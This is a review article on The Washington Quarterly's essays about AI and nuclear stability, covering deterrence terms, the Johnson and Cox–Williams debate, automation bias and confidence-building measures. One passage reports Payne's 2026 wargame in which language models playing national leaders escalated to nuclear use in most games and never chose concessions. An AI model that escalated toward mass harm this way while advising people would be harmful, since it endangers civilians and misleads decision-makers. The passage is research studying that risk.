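# The Washington Quarterly on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology and Great-Power Strategy

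## The journal, its readers and the strategic terms its authors use

The Washington Quarterly (TWQ) is an American journal of foreign policy and international security that began in 1978. The Elliott School of International Affairs at George Washington University hosts it, and Taylor and Francis publishes it under the Routledge imprint. Its readers are mostly officials, diplomats, intelligence analysts and journalists who make foreign policy or follow it closely. A few of its essays are about artificial intelligence (AI). In 2020 and 2021 these essays discussed nuclear war and ways to make military accidents less likely, and by 2025 they discussed an AI race between the United States and China. The essays rely on terms from nuclear strategy, most of which date from the Cold War.

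### From a think tank to a university

The journal started at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that was still part of Georgetown University in 1978 and became an independent non-profit organisation in 1987. The first three issues appeared as *The Washington Review of Strategic and International Studies*. MIT Press was the first outside publisher, though apparently not from the first issue, since Heidelberg University Library's catalogue lists CSIS as the publisher at the start. Taylor and Francis took over from MIT Press in 2008.

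The Elliott School began hosting the journal with the spring 2014 issue. The school's dean, Michael E. Brown, presented the move in GW Today's *Elliott School of International Affairs Acquires the Washington Quarterly* (2014) as a good fit for a school that wants policymakers to use its research.

Alexander T. J. Lennon has been editor-in-chief since 1999, according to the Elliott School of International Affairs, through a change of publisher and a change of host. He studies the grand strategies of the major powers, especially the United States and China, and nuclear strategy, particularly deterrence and efforts to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. He has also worked at the State Department. He wrote his doctoral dissertation on "track-two" networks, the unofficial meetings where scholars and former officials from rival countries discuss matters their governments find hard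 to raise. TWQ's essays on AI approach the subject through these same topics. The overlap may be a coincidence, since nuclear weapons and China occupy much of Washington's security debate, but an editor's interests have more influence at a journal where outside referees have no formal say.

### How essays get in and who can read them

Anyone may email a manuscript to The Washington Quarterly at any time of year. The editors ask for about 5,000 words, excluding references, written in an engaging style for informed generalists. They want an assessment of a strategic change that leads to predictions or policy recommendations for the near future. Acceptance is at the editor's discretion, and the editors state on the submission page that TWQ "is not a peer-reviewed publication." Some library catalogues wrongly list it as refereed, including that of Tritonia, a university library in Finland, and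 a reader who finds a TWQ essay through such a catalogue could easily give it more authority than the editors claim.

Contributors come from inside and outside the United States and from different professions and political camps. The editors list their themes as the future of global order and the American role in it, rising powers such as China and India, nuclear security, the prospects of democracy, sanctions and other forms of coercion, disinformation, and cross-border threats such as climate change, pandemics and terrorism. AI is not on the list. Essays about it have fitted under nuclear security or the rise of China, which helps explain why their authors say much about missiles and rivalry but rather little about how AI systems work.

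The latest issue and a few older essays relevant to current news are free on the Elliott School's site. The rest of the archive requires a subscription from Taylor and Francis, except for articles whose authors have paid for open access or put a copy in a university repository.

### What a policy essay offers as evidence

A TWQ essay usually arranges other people's published findings into an argument about where events are heading, then ends with advice. James Johnson's 2020 essay, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, is typical. Johnson, then a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, included 55 endnotes but presented no new data. His claim that Chinese planners worry about failing to detect an attack relies on an article by the analyst Lora Saalman in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The essay closes with recommendations to the great powers.

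There are exceptions. Viking Bohman, Audrye Wong and Victor Ferguson documented more than 200 cases of Chinese economic sanctions for The Washington Quarterly, and Victor Cha reported his own survey of South Korean strategic elites. Neither approach is possible for nuclear war fought with AI, because there are no cases to count.

*International Security*, a research journal in the same field, works very differently. Under its *Submission Guidelines*, articles normally run 8,000 to 15,000 words, two or three outside experts review each one without knowing who wrote it, and the editors reject short papers that are mainly "opinion and advocacy." They also prefer work that people will still read in a decade, whereas TWQ's editors ask about the near future.

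Many TWQ authors also publish in refereed journals, and an argument can be good without a referee, so the lack of refereeing doesn't make the journal's essays unreliable. But readers have to check for themselves whether the note behind each claim leads to a measurement, a historical case or just another analyst's opinion. On AI and nuclear weapons, it very often leads to another analyst's opinion.

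### The vocabulary, in a crisis over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island about 100 miles off its coast. The United States sells arms to Taiwan and has left open whether it would fight for the island. Suppose Chinese warships surround Taiwan and the American president sends aircraft carriers.

Each government is now trying to practise *deterrence*, which means persuading an opponent not to act by convincing him that he would lose more than he would gain. American commanders can try to convince Chinese leaders that an invasion would fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. The commanders can also threaten to make China suffer even if the invasion succeeds, which is deterrence by punishment. Nuclear weapons back both threats, and the two governments also have to deter each other from using them.

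A *first strike* here means a nuclear attack intended to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used. *First use* is broader and covers being the first to fire any nuclear weapon, even a single one at a ship. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. *Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.

A gain of a few percentage points in finding targets can remove most of a country's nuclear deterrent, as some invented figures show. Suppose China has 400 warheads and an American first strike would destroy 95 percent of them, leaving 20. If missile defences stopped half of those, ten American cities would still be at risk, and it is hard to imagine a president accepting that for the sake of Taiwan. If the Americans got better at finding mobile launchers and the strike destroyed 99.5 percent, only two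 warheads would survive, and the defences might well stop both. This is why strategists pay such close attention to any technology that helps one side locate the other's missiles.

*Strategic stability* is a situation in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first, even in a crisis. Johnson concedes that there is no universally accepted definition and no agreed way to measure it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), finds the idea much clearer in the abstract than in particular cases. Both still treat the pressure to strike first as central. Horowitz adds that stability does not rule out war, but a war should start only because someone decided that a core interest was worth fighting for, never out of fear of waiting.

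Fear of waiting can lead to a war that neither side wants. Chinese leaders who think a first strike would destroy their weapons have a reason to launch early, before they lose them. American leaders who understand this have a reason to strike before the Chinese do, and Chinese leaders who follow that reasoning become more nervous still. A secure second-strike capability removes this pressure because a government that can still retaliate after an attack doesn't need to launch first.

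Whether China has a secure second-strike capability is therefore a central question, and the answer has shifted. In 2020 Johnson counted China, with North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps Russia, among the states less confident of being able to strike back. Four years later *Keeping a U.S.-China Conflict over Taiwan Under the Nuclear Threshold* (Geist, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2024) started from the judgement that China had achieved one. The paper came from RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the armed forces. RAND's judgement is an outside estimate of Chinese forces, while Johnson's concerns China's own confidence. That confidence is what matters in a crisis, and it is harder for outsiders to estimate.

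### Warning systems and their errors

Surviving warheads are useless if nobody can order their launch. *Nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3) are the sensors, networks and procedures leaders use to detect attacks and to order or withhold nuclear use. In the Taiwan crisis, China's NC3 would include the radars and satellites that detect missiles, the command posts, the links to launch crews and the rules about who may order a launch. Leaders use the same links to order a launch and to stop one, so damage to NC3 can make both harder.

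*Early warning* is the part of NC3 that detects incoming missiles. It can produce a *false positive*, which is a warning of an attack that is not happening, or a *false negative*, which is a failure to warn of a real attack. With a given set of sensors, engineers usually cannot reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. If they set the system to react to fainter signals, it will miss fewer missiles but more often mistake sunlight, satellites and flocks of birds for missiles.

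The best-known false positive came in 1983, when Oko, a Soviet early-warning system that did not use machine learning, showed American missiles on their way. As Horowitz recounts, the officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed had Petrov trusted the system. That is possible, although his superiors would still have had to make their own decision, and nobody knows what it would have been.

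False alarms deserve more weight than their frequency suggests. A warning system that wrongly reported a nuclear attack on one day in 10,000 would sound very reliable, but it would produce a false alarm about every 27 years. No country has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945, before such systems existed, so every attack they have reported has been a false alarm. Chinese planners, however, seem to worry more about false negatives, in which the system misses a real attack. According to Johnson, they have given priority to avoiding this error because they doubt that their warning systems could cope with a disarming American strike. If he is right, a more sensitive Chinese system would make Chinese leaders feel safer in peacetime but raise the odds of a false alarm during a crisis.

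### How a conventional war could turn nuclear

Now suppose the fighting has begun. Chinese missiles are hitting American ships, and to protect the fleet, American bombers attack a command post on the mainland that directs the launchers. The post also passes orders to nuclear units, so Chinese officers lose part of their NC3 and cannot tell whether this is an ordinary air raid or the start of an attempt to disarm them.

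This is *inadvertent escalation*, in which a conflict grows more violent because one side's deliberate act crosses a line it did not know the other had drawn. It differs from deliberate escalation, such as a Chinese decision to use a nuclear weapon because the invasion is failing, and from accidental escalation, where a crew fires by mistake or equipment malfunctions. RAND researchers drew these distinctions in an earlier study, *Dangerous Thresholds*, for which they also ran an expert exercise on a war over Taiwan, as Small Wars Journal reported. Geist and colleagues treat the three as points on a spectrum, which seems sensible because a real decision to launch could involve a faulty reading, a misjudged motive and some desperation.

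Specialists call the underlying problem *entanglement*, meaning that nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, locations or lines of command. The International Security policy brief *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* describes American, Chinese and Russian nuclear command systems as increasingly vulnerable to non-nuclear attack. Johnson argues that in any future war between the United States and China, American forces would have a strong incentive to attack China's mobile missiles and their command systems early, and that Chinese leaders could mistake this for the prelude to a nuclear first strike. He also suspects that Chinese strategists trust too much in their no-first-use pledge. They regard it as a firebreak between conventional and nuclear war, and may therefore overlook how a misreading could turn a conventional war nuclear.

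Geist and colleagues examined 17 ways a war over Taiwan in about 2030 might lead to Chinese nuclear first use. Some involve entanglement, others desperation, misperception, accident or the meddling of a third country. They found that the choice of targets matters most among the factors under American control. But a command post that bombers spare for fear of escalation can keep directing missiles at American ships, and the researchers expect that commanders will have to trade military effect and the safety of their own forces against the nuclear risk. They advise the Air Force to prepare several sets of targets that would achieve similar effects, so that a president who forbids some strikes on the mainland can still order others.

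Concerned about inadvertent escalation, members of Congress used the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 to request a report on how the Pentagon takes it into account. The resulting report was titled "Managing Risks of Nuclear Escalation." *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, a commentary in Defense News, points out that the title leaves out the word "inadvertent", presumably on purpose.

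An article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), another Washington think tank, disputes this worry on historical grounds. It argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a good reason to doubt that a collision between two ships off Taiwan would by itself start a war. It is a weaker objection to the RAND scenarios, which begin after a war has started and concern how it might turn nuclear. There is little historical evidence for either side on that question, because no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a large conventional war.

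## 2020 and 2021: does AI make nuclear war more likely?

In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* (The Washington Quarterly, volume 43, number 2, 2020), James Johnson argued that AI would make nuclear war more likely by worsening existing dangers between nuclear powers, above all between the United States and China. The following spring, Jessica Cox and Heather Williams stated the opposite conclusion in the title of an essay for the same journal. Neither side could point to a nuclear crisis that involved AI, and nobody has publicly documented one since. The dispute therefore depends on how plausible each step of the reasoning is, and on examples from other settings.

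### Four features of AI and two conditions

Johnson thinks films such as *The Terminator* have given people an exaggerated idea of what military AI can do, and he doubts that AI alone would transform strategy. He worries instead about armed forces adding AI to weapons they already have, especially accurate conventional missiles that could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces.

The first feature Johnson considers destabilising is speed. In 2020 Patriot and similar missile-defence batteries could already track and shoot down targets without a human decision, but they could not improve their own performance. He expected AI to let them do so, and to speed up combat until commanders could no longer follow it, let alone stop it.

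Bias is another risk, because engineers build their own assumptions into a system, often without noticing. Johnson fears feedback loops in which a machine's skewed output alarms leaders, and their reaction then seems to confirm the alarm.

Johnson argues that AI helps both sides in a cyberattack. It can detect odd behaviour on a network and find flaws in software before an attacker does, but it also reduces the labour and skill that a long, stealthy intrusion requires. He thinks an intruder might even gain control of a nuclear command system. He adds that Chinese analysts would regard an intrusion into China's NC3 as highly escalatory even if the intruder only wanted to spy.

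He uses the term "non-human decision-making" mostly to discuss the kinds of mistakes machines make. Copies of the same software at every radar station could all make the same mistake at once and keep making it, whereas a tired officer makes only one. Software is also bad at judging intent, so it might treat an adversary's attempt to calm a crisis as preparation for an attack.

Johnson expects these features to aggravate two existing conditions. One is that nine states now have nuclear weapons, and he reasons that some may field unsafe AI to get ahead of the others. He also thinks that better intelligence from AI is unlikely to reassure anyone, because that would require equal access to it, shared trust in its accuracy and benign intentions on all sides. These requirements seem too strict. During the Cold War, satellites let the American and Soviet governments count each other's missile silos,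 which helped make arms control treaties possible, although neither government thought the other's intentions were benign.

The other condition is that Americans and Chinese hold different beliefs about escalation. According to Johnson, Chinese strategists are confident that they can keep a conventional war from turning nuclear, but they think nobody could limit a nuclear war once it had begun. American strategists worry more than the Chinese about a conventional war turning nuclear, and less about whether a nuclear war could be limited. In a crisis, the Americans might therefore overestimate the chance that China would use nuclear weapons and underestimate how heavily it would retaliate if they used theirs. Both sides also trust in *escalation dominance*, the ability to prevail at each higher level of violence so that the opponent gives up, so each could keep escalating because it expects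 the other to stop. This is the most convincing part of the essay, and it would be just as true without AI.

### From faster weapons to automatic retaliation

Johnson's most alarming claim is that faster conventional warfare could lead a weaker nuclear state to automate its retaliation. His reasoning is easier to judge when set out in steps:

1. One side adds AI to its missiles, drones and defences, which begin to react faster than people can.
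2. Commanders on the other side cannot keep up, so they hand more of their own decisions to machines.
3. Their political leaders begin to fear that an attack could be over before they had decided anything.
4. If these leaders already doubt their second-strike capability, they arrange for machines to order nuclear retaliation. Johnson thinks China, North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps Russia would be the most inclined to do so.
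5. The warning software meets something it has never encountered, reports an attack that is not happening, and nobody is in a position to overrule it.

The first two steps are plausible and have already partly happened in missile defence. Horowitz accepts that the third is a risk, though he points out that nuclear war plans already account for sudden conventional defeat.

The fourth step is weak because a frightened government has other ways to protect its deterrent. It can build more missiles, hide them better, put some on submarines, or authorise officers in the field to launch if the capital is destroyed. Most of these cost more than software, and the last has its own dangers, but they all leave people in charge. Horowitz argues that leaders dislike arrangements that limit their choices during escalation, and that armed forces want full control over their most destructive weapons. China,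 the first country on Johnson's list, has also moved away from the position he described. RAND researchers judged by 2024 that it had a secure second-strike capability, and Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden that November that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. North Korea and Pakistan fit the argument better, and Horowitz names both as countries that might be tempted to automate.

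The one partial precedent is a Soviet system called Perimeter. According to most of the accounts Horowitz draws on, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the General Staff. If nobody replied, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to strike. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. It did not use machine learning, the kind of AI that derives its rules from data. Perimeter suggests that a nuclear power afraid of losing its leaders will automate part of its retaliation, though the Soviet designers apparently did not let the system launch nuclear missiles without the involvement of officers.

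If a state did take the fourth step, the fifth would be a serious danger. Engineers would have to train the warning software on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones, and they could not know how it would respond to an event they had not imagined.

Johnson also suggests that AI might make a crisis safer, because an opponent who is unsure what an AI-equipped force will do may act more cautiously. A weaker state could then hand decisions to machines on purpose, hoping that a rival would hesitate to attack a country whose response nobody could call off. A 2025 survey experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz offers some evidence that such threats work. It found, as Kenneth Payne reports in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. Johnson argues that a government can hardly demonstrate such an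 arrangement before a crisis, so it could just as easily make the crisis worse. That is a fair point, but his concession that AI might make a crisis safer is hard to reconcile with his description of military AI as "inherently destabilizing".

### What his examples can support

In the "flash crash" of 2010, American shares lost about a trillion dollars within minutes, and automated trading programs amplified the fall. This was automation, and Johnson's account does not depend on the programs having learned anything. The crash is good evidence that fast systems can interact in ways their owners did not intend. Johnson applies it to cyberspace, missile defence and anti-satellite weapons, where machines might well act without waiting for approval, and he rightly notes that no authority could stop two armies the way an exchange can halt trading. The crash is much weaker evidence about nuclear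 launch, because the traders had already allowed their programs to act.

VRYAN was a Soviet computer program from the Cold War, meant to warn leaders in Moscow of an American surprise attack. Soviet officials often fed it biased data, and its output increased their fear that the United States was seeking the ability to win by striking first. Johnson discusses VRYAN under the heading of bias in machine learning, although it was an ordinary program and the bias came from people. The example does support the narrower claim that a computer can make a government's existing fears look like independent evidence. A machine-learning system trained on the same data could do this too, and its operators would find it harder to see why.

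In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, calling the drone a hazard to shipping. American officials called the seizure unlawful, and China returned the drone after several days of argument. Chinese sailors took the drone and diplomats settled the dispute, so AI had no part in it. Johnson uses the episode to show that states have no agreed rules for uncrewed craft, which is true. But the episode is poor evidence of escalation because the dispute didn't escalate, and the absence of a crew may have made it easier for both governments to stay calm.

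His smaller examples are similar. In 2011 malware infected the cockpits from which American crews flew drones, but those cockpits used conventional computers. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at Vandenberg Air Force Base went ahead with a missile test because they followed procedure too rigidly, which was a human failure. Johnson himself says that a 2018 Tesla crash did not necessarily involve AI. Only one of these examples clearly shows machine learning going wrong, an image classifier that identified a baby's toothbrush as a baseball bat. Together the examples support a worry about automation in general, and in 2020 there were few others to cite.

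### The case that AI can strengthen stability

Cox and Williams published *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021) online on 24 March 2021, in volume 44, number 1, pages 69 to 85. Cox had been director of nuclear policy at NATO since 2018 and had earlier handled arms control at the US National Security Council, according to the contributors' notes in Morgan and Péczeli (2024). Williams had been leading projects on emerging technology and the future of arms control at King's College London, according to her biography in *Remaining relevant* (2020).

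The subtitle is *How Artificial Intelligence Can Strengthen Nuclear Stability*. Cox and Williams thus claim on their title page that AI cannot be kept out and that it can make nuclear deterrence safer. Other writers have since given reasons for both claims.

AI looks hard to avoid in NC3. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the Arms Control Association explains that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that many other military networks feed into them or could do so. The association expects AI to enter NC3 over the next decade. Herbert Lin (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that staff in nuclear commands almost certainly already use AI in a harmless form, through word processors that finish their sentences.

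The argument that AI can help usually starts with early warning, because software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to check the report and think. Marion Messmer argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand its risks better. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) adds that AI could make second-strike forces more resilient. Horowitz argues that uncrewed submarines or bombers that stayed out for months would be harder to destroy than those that keep returning to base, though he recognises that arming them with nuclear weapons might also weaken human control. Lin suggests a more modest use in the Pentagon's continuous screening of people who work with nuclear weapons, where AI could pick out cases of debt, drug use and other warning signs for a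 human to review.

Johnson and the optimists disagree about early warning and intelligence. He expects AI to produce more false alarms and thinks better intelligence is unlikely to be stabilising. But Cox and Williams claim in their subtitle only that AI "can" help stability, and much of Johnson's essay is about drone swarms, missile defence, cyber weapons and automated launch. AI could make those more dangerous and still be useful for screening staff. It could also help with arms control, one of Cox and Williams's keywords, for instance by helping inspectors search satellite images for undeclared missiles. Johnson does not consider this use. In February 2025, Lin did a rough search with a chatbot and found the literature on AI and nuclear weapons mostly negative, but he had first excluded work on arms control and verification.

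Matthew Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, argued that the whole discussion gave too much weight to technology and too little to geopolitics. He advised the United States to maintain its lead in innovation and to keep destabilising technologies away from states that want to overturn the existing order. This advice makes sense from Washington, but a Chinese planner would probably see the American lead itself as the threat, which returns to Johnson's point about a weaker state that doubts its second-strike capability.

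### Automation bias

Whether AI in early warning helps or harms depends heavily on the people who use it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those without it did better. People with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot at friendly aircraft after misidentifying them, and Horowitz blames their operators' false confidence in the system. His other example, the 2009 Air France crash, is a poor one because the autopilot had disconnected before the pilots stalled the aircraft.

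Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, can make a warning system more dangerous even when the machine improves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system produces one false alarm a year and the officers on watch catch 99 out of 100. A false alarm then gets past them about once a century. If an AI system replaces it and produces only one false alarm every ten years, but the officers trust it so much that they catch only half of them, one gets past them about every 20 years, which is five times as often.

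This is why Lin finds official promises to keep a human "in the loop" inadequate. A president whose only information is an AI system's confident recommendation is technically in the loop but has no means of judging it. Lin adds that governments have not said whether the loop includes the assessment of early-warning data. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into a live American warning computer, and Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. That may be too strong. Officers discovered the error by checking with the radar and satellite stations, and software connected directly to those stations might have detected the same discrepancy if someone had designed it to check whether its inputs were reliable.

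Lin advises judging each use separately. He considers AI less risky where mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output, the answer can be checked against a known truth, and the rest of the system works without AI. Predicting which missile part will fail next meets these conditions fairly well, but recommending a response to an attack meets almost none of them.

Horowitz tries to reconcile the two sides by considering how trust in a technology changes over time. He expects users to trust a new technology too much at first, too little once it has disappointed them, and eventually about as much as they should. The risk to stability is greatest in the first period. In the second, officers may ignore software that would have exposed a false alarm, much as Union generals in the American Civil War distrusted repeating rifles that already worked. Horowitz admits that not all technologies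 follow this path, and that slightly too much distrust of a system that detects missile attacks could be useful.

Horowitz and Johnson both think the deciding factor is how confident each state is in its second-strike capability, since a confident state has little reason to gamble on AI. They disagree about how easily AI could destroy that confidence. Johnson expects AI to make missiles easier to find. Horowitz replies that an attacker would have to track every mobile launcher at once, pass on their positions and hit them before they moved, and that limited battery power and poor underwater communications protect submarines. He concedes that faster progress in AI, batteries and communications could weaken these objections. He also says the evidence is too limited to support even a weak empirical claim, which is a good reason to treat his conclusion, like Johnson's, as a hypothesis.

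### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In February 2026 Payne, who works at King's College London, published an experiment on a use of AI that contributors to the 2020 and 2021 debate had barely anticipated. He had three large language models, the technology behind chatbots, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. Each pair played six games and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

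On every turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The two sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attack on cities. Payne ranked the actions on a numerical scale that the models could not see. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that pushed the action further up the scale.

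In 95 percent of games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Games in which it reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
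|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme actions to that level.

These figures are less frightening than they look. Two of the actions that Payne ranks above tactical use are threats, so the 95 percent may include games in which neither side fired a nuclear weapon. The rules also rewarded aggression, so a model that conceded nothing was, in a sense, playing well. The side that chose the higher-ranked action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, a large enough lead won the game, and civilian deaths did not affect the score. In one scenario Payne told the models that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction".

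GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. The median of its highest move in each game was 175 on Payne's scale without a deadline, the level of moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 with one, the level of threatening whole cities. An official who had tested it only in slow crises would have thought it restrained. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios with more desperate wording, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. There were also only a few games of each kind.

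Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and his experiment does not test Johnson's argument about automatic retaliation. The experiment is more relevant to AI that advises leaders or helps officials study crises. Robert Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, thinks that reducing human involvement in launch decisions is probably too risky, but wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how wars escalate. Payne also sees promise in this, provided that researchers first check the models against human behaviour. In one such check in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and, by Payne's account, found the models significantly more aggressive. The experts knew that they were playing a game too, and nobody can say how closely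 their choices resemble those of real leaders.

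## From 2021: a proposal for confidence-building measures, and what governments did

Rival governments that agree on little else can share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn proposed confidence-building measures for AI to serve that interest in *Leading in Artificial Intelligence through Confidence Building Measures* (The Washington Quarterly, volume 44, number 4, 2021). A *confidence-building measure* (CBM) is a step, such as sharing information, giving notice or opening a hotline, that lowers the risk of war by accident or misreading without limiting weapons. Horowitz directed Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, where Kahn had been a research fellow.

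Horowitz and Kahn distinguish three risks, which Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) summarise in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. An accident happens when an AI system malfunctions. Inadvertent escalation happens when leaders or operators worsen a confrontation by using a system inappropriately. Unintentional conflict can follow when uncertainty about an algorithm's behaviour makes it hard for states to signal their intentions.

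Suppose an American uncrewed boat is patrolling near Taiwan. If its software mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat and opens fire, that is an accident. If a commander sends it among Chinese coastguard ships without anyone having tested it for that setting, and it treats their usual manoeuvres at close range as an attack, that is inadvertent escalation. If it turns sharply towards a Chinese destroyer for a harmless reason, the destroyer's captain may not know whether anyone in Washington intended the turn, and unintentional conflict could follow. Better testing would help prevent the mistake with the fishing boat, but it wouldn't help much with the destroyer, because a boat that works perfectly can still alarm a captain who doesn't know the rules it follows.

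### Why the United States would go first

The word "leading" in the title has two senses, which a companion article makes clearer. In *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI* (2021), published eight days before Biden took office, Horowitz and Kahn argued that he could foster cooperation on military AI and make the competition safer while still pursuing American military leadership.

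Horowitz gave more detail in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a CNAS report he wrote with Paul Scharre. A government could take many of the steps it describes on its own. The Pentagon had already adopted principles for military AI in early 2020, and Horowitz and Scharre thought such documents could encourage other governments to do the same and help officials at home who wanted more careful testing. They also suggested that the Pentagon publish how it tests AI systems, but not the systems' technical details.

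Horowitz and Scharre recognise that this could help a rival build better weapons, but they say only that governments would have to weigh the danger of a rival's AI being reliable against the danger of it being unreliable. Which is worse surely depends on the system. Americans would be safer if Chinese early-warning software produced fewer false alarms, but it is hard to see what they would gain from more accurate Chinese anti-ship missiles.

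### What the Cold War measures did

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Later measures included notifying the other side of military movements, inviting observers to exercises and agreeing on rules for encounters between forces. Horowitz and Scharre list possible equivalents for AI, including academic meetings, shared civilian research on AI safety and areas closed to autonomous systems. They offer these as ideas to examine, without specifically advocating any of them.

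The record since the Cold War is mixed. Agreements between India and China did not prevent the deadly border clashes of 2020, but both sides mostly avoided firearms, as they had agreed in 1996 and 2005, which probably saved lives. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, warned that Cold War measures would be unlikely to succeed today unless governments adapted them. They saw dialogue partly as a way to learn, because states with no combat experience of a new weapon cannot be sure how it changes the unwritten rules of war.

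### The Incidents at Sea Agreement, applied to a drone boat

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, and a captain sometimes had to guess whether a manoeuvre was harassment or the start of an attack. Negotiations began in 1967 and produced the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It required captains to avoid dangerous manoeuvres and mock attacks and to signal what they were doing, but it didn't limit what ships either navy could build. The two navies met regularly to go through complaints.

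Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on this model. Before the drone boat's patrol, the American navy would tell the Chinese navy that autonomous boats would be operating in the area. Each boat would carry lights or broadcast a radio signal to show that nobody was steering it. Both governments would already have published rules for their boats, such as never firing first and staying a set distance from crewed warships. The two navies would also have a hotline.

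Now the boat swerves towards the Chinese destroyer to avoid a floating container. Without an agreement, the destroyer's captain may have a minute to decide whether to sink the boat. An agreement gives him some reason to expect that it won't fire unless he does, so he can wait. His superiors can call the Americans, who can explain the swerve before either government has to respond in public. The Chinese also know that the boat will shoot back if they fire on it, which gives them a reason not to.

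The arrangement could fail in several ways. Nobody on a destroyer can see what a boat's software will do next, whereas a captain in 1972 could see where a gun was pointing. Engineers can change the software overnight, so a year of good behaviour shows only how last year's version acted in peacetime. The rule against firing first also offers little protection against a boat that is itself a bomb, because it attacks by approaching.

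Horowitz and Scharre discuss other weaknesses. A government could mark its boats falsely. Operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems, and foreign officers would probably understand them less well. States also abandon rules that put them at too great a disadvantage in war. In the First World War, submarines had to surface and expose themselves to follow the customary rules for attacking merchant ships, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

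The existing agreements also have gaps. The 1972 text defines aircraft as manned craft. In 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. According to CNAS (2024), this would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The article, also published in War on the Rocks, calls on the United States and China to amend their 1998 and 2014 air and sea agreements to cover uncrewed craft. Amending them would be quicker than negotiating a new treaty, but they have not stopped dangerous encounters between crewed ships and aircraft.

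### The objection about verification

Inspectors can't count algorithms as easily as missiles, so sceptics may doubt the value of promises about software. Letting inspectors examine the code can prove compliance, but it can also expose weaknesses for a rival to exploit, a problem Lamberth and Scharre (2023) discuss in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. For example, a navy that showed China its targeting code would reveal how to fool the system.

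Horowitz and Scharre reply that compliance with some useful rules can be checked without seeing the code. For example, the Chinese navy can watch whether a boat keeps its distance. Governments would also follow the best rules out of self-interest, as drivers keep to the agreed side of the road to avoid a crash. According to Shoker and colleagues, the essay in The Washington Quarterly adds that confidence-building measures can start small and grow into formal rules, which suits governments that distrust each other.

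This is a good answer for encounters at sea in peacetime. It works less well for nuclear command, where outsiders can't observe any behaviour until it is too late. Horowitz and Scharre argue that cheating on a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches would do little harm, because most states would sign only if they already kept humans in control. But then the pledge would change little, and the state most tempted to automate its retaliation would stay out or cheat. They also concede that giving up automatic retaliation could make a frightened government more likely to strike first. The pledge would probably still have a modest benefit, since it might help officials inside a nuclear state resist a later proposal to automate.

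### Documented use of the essay

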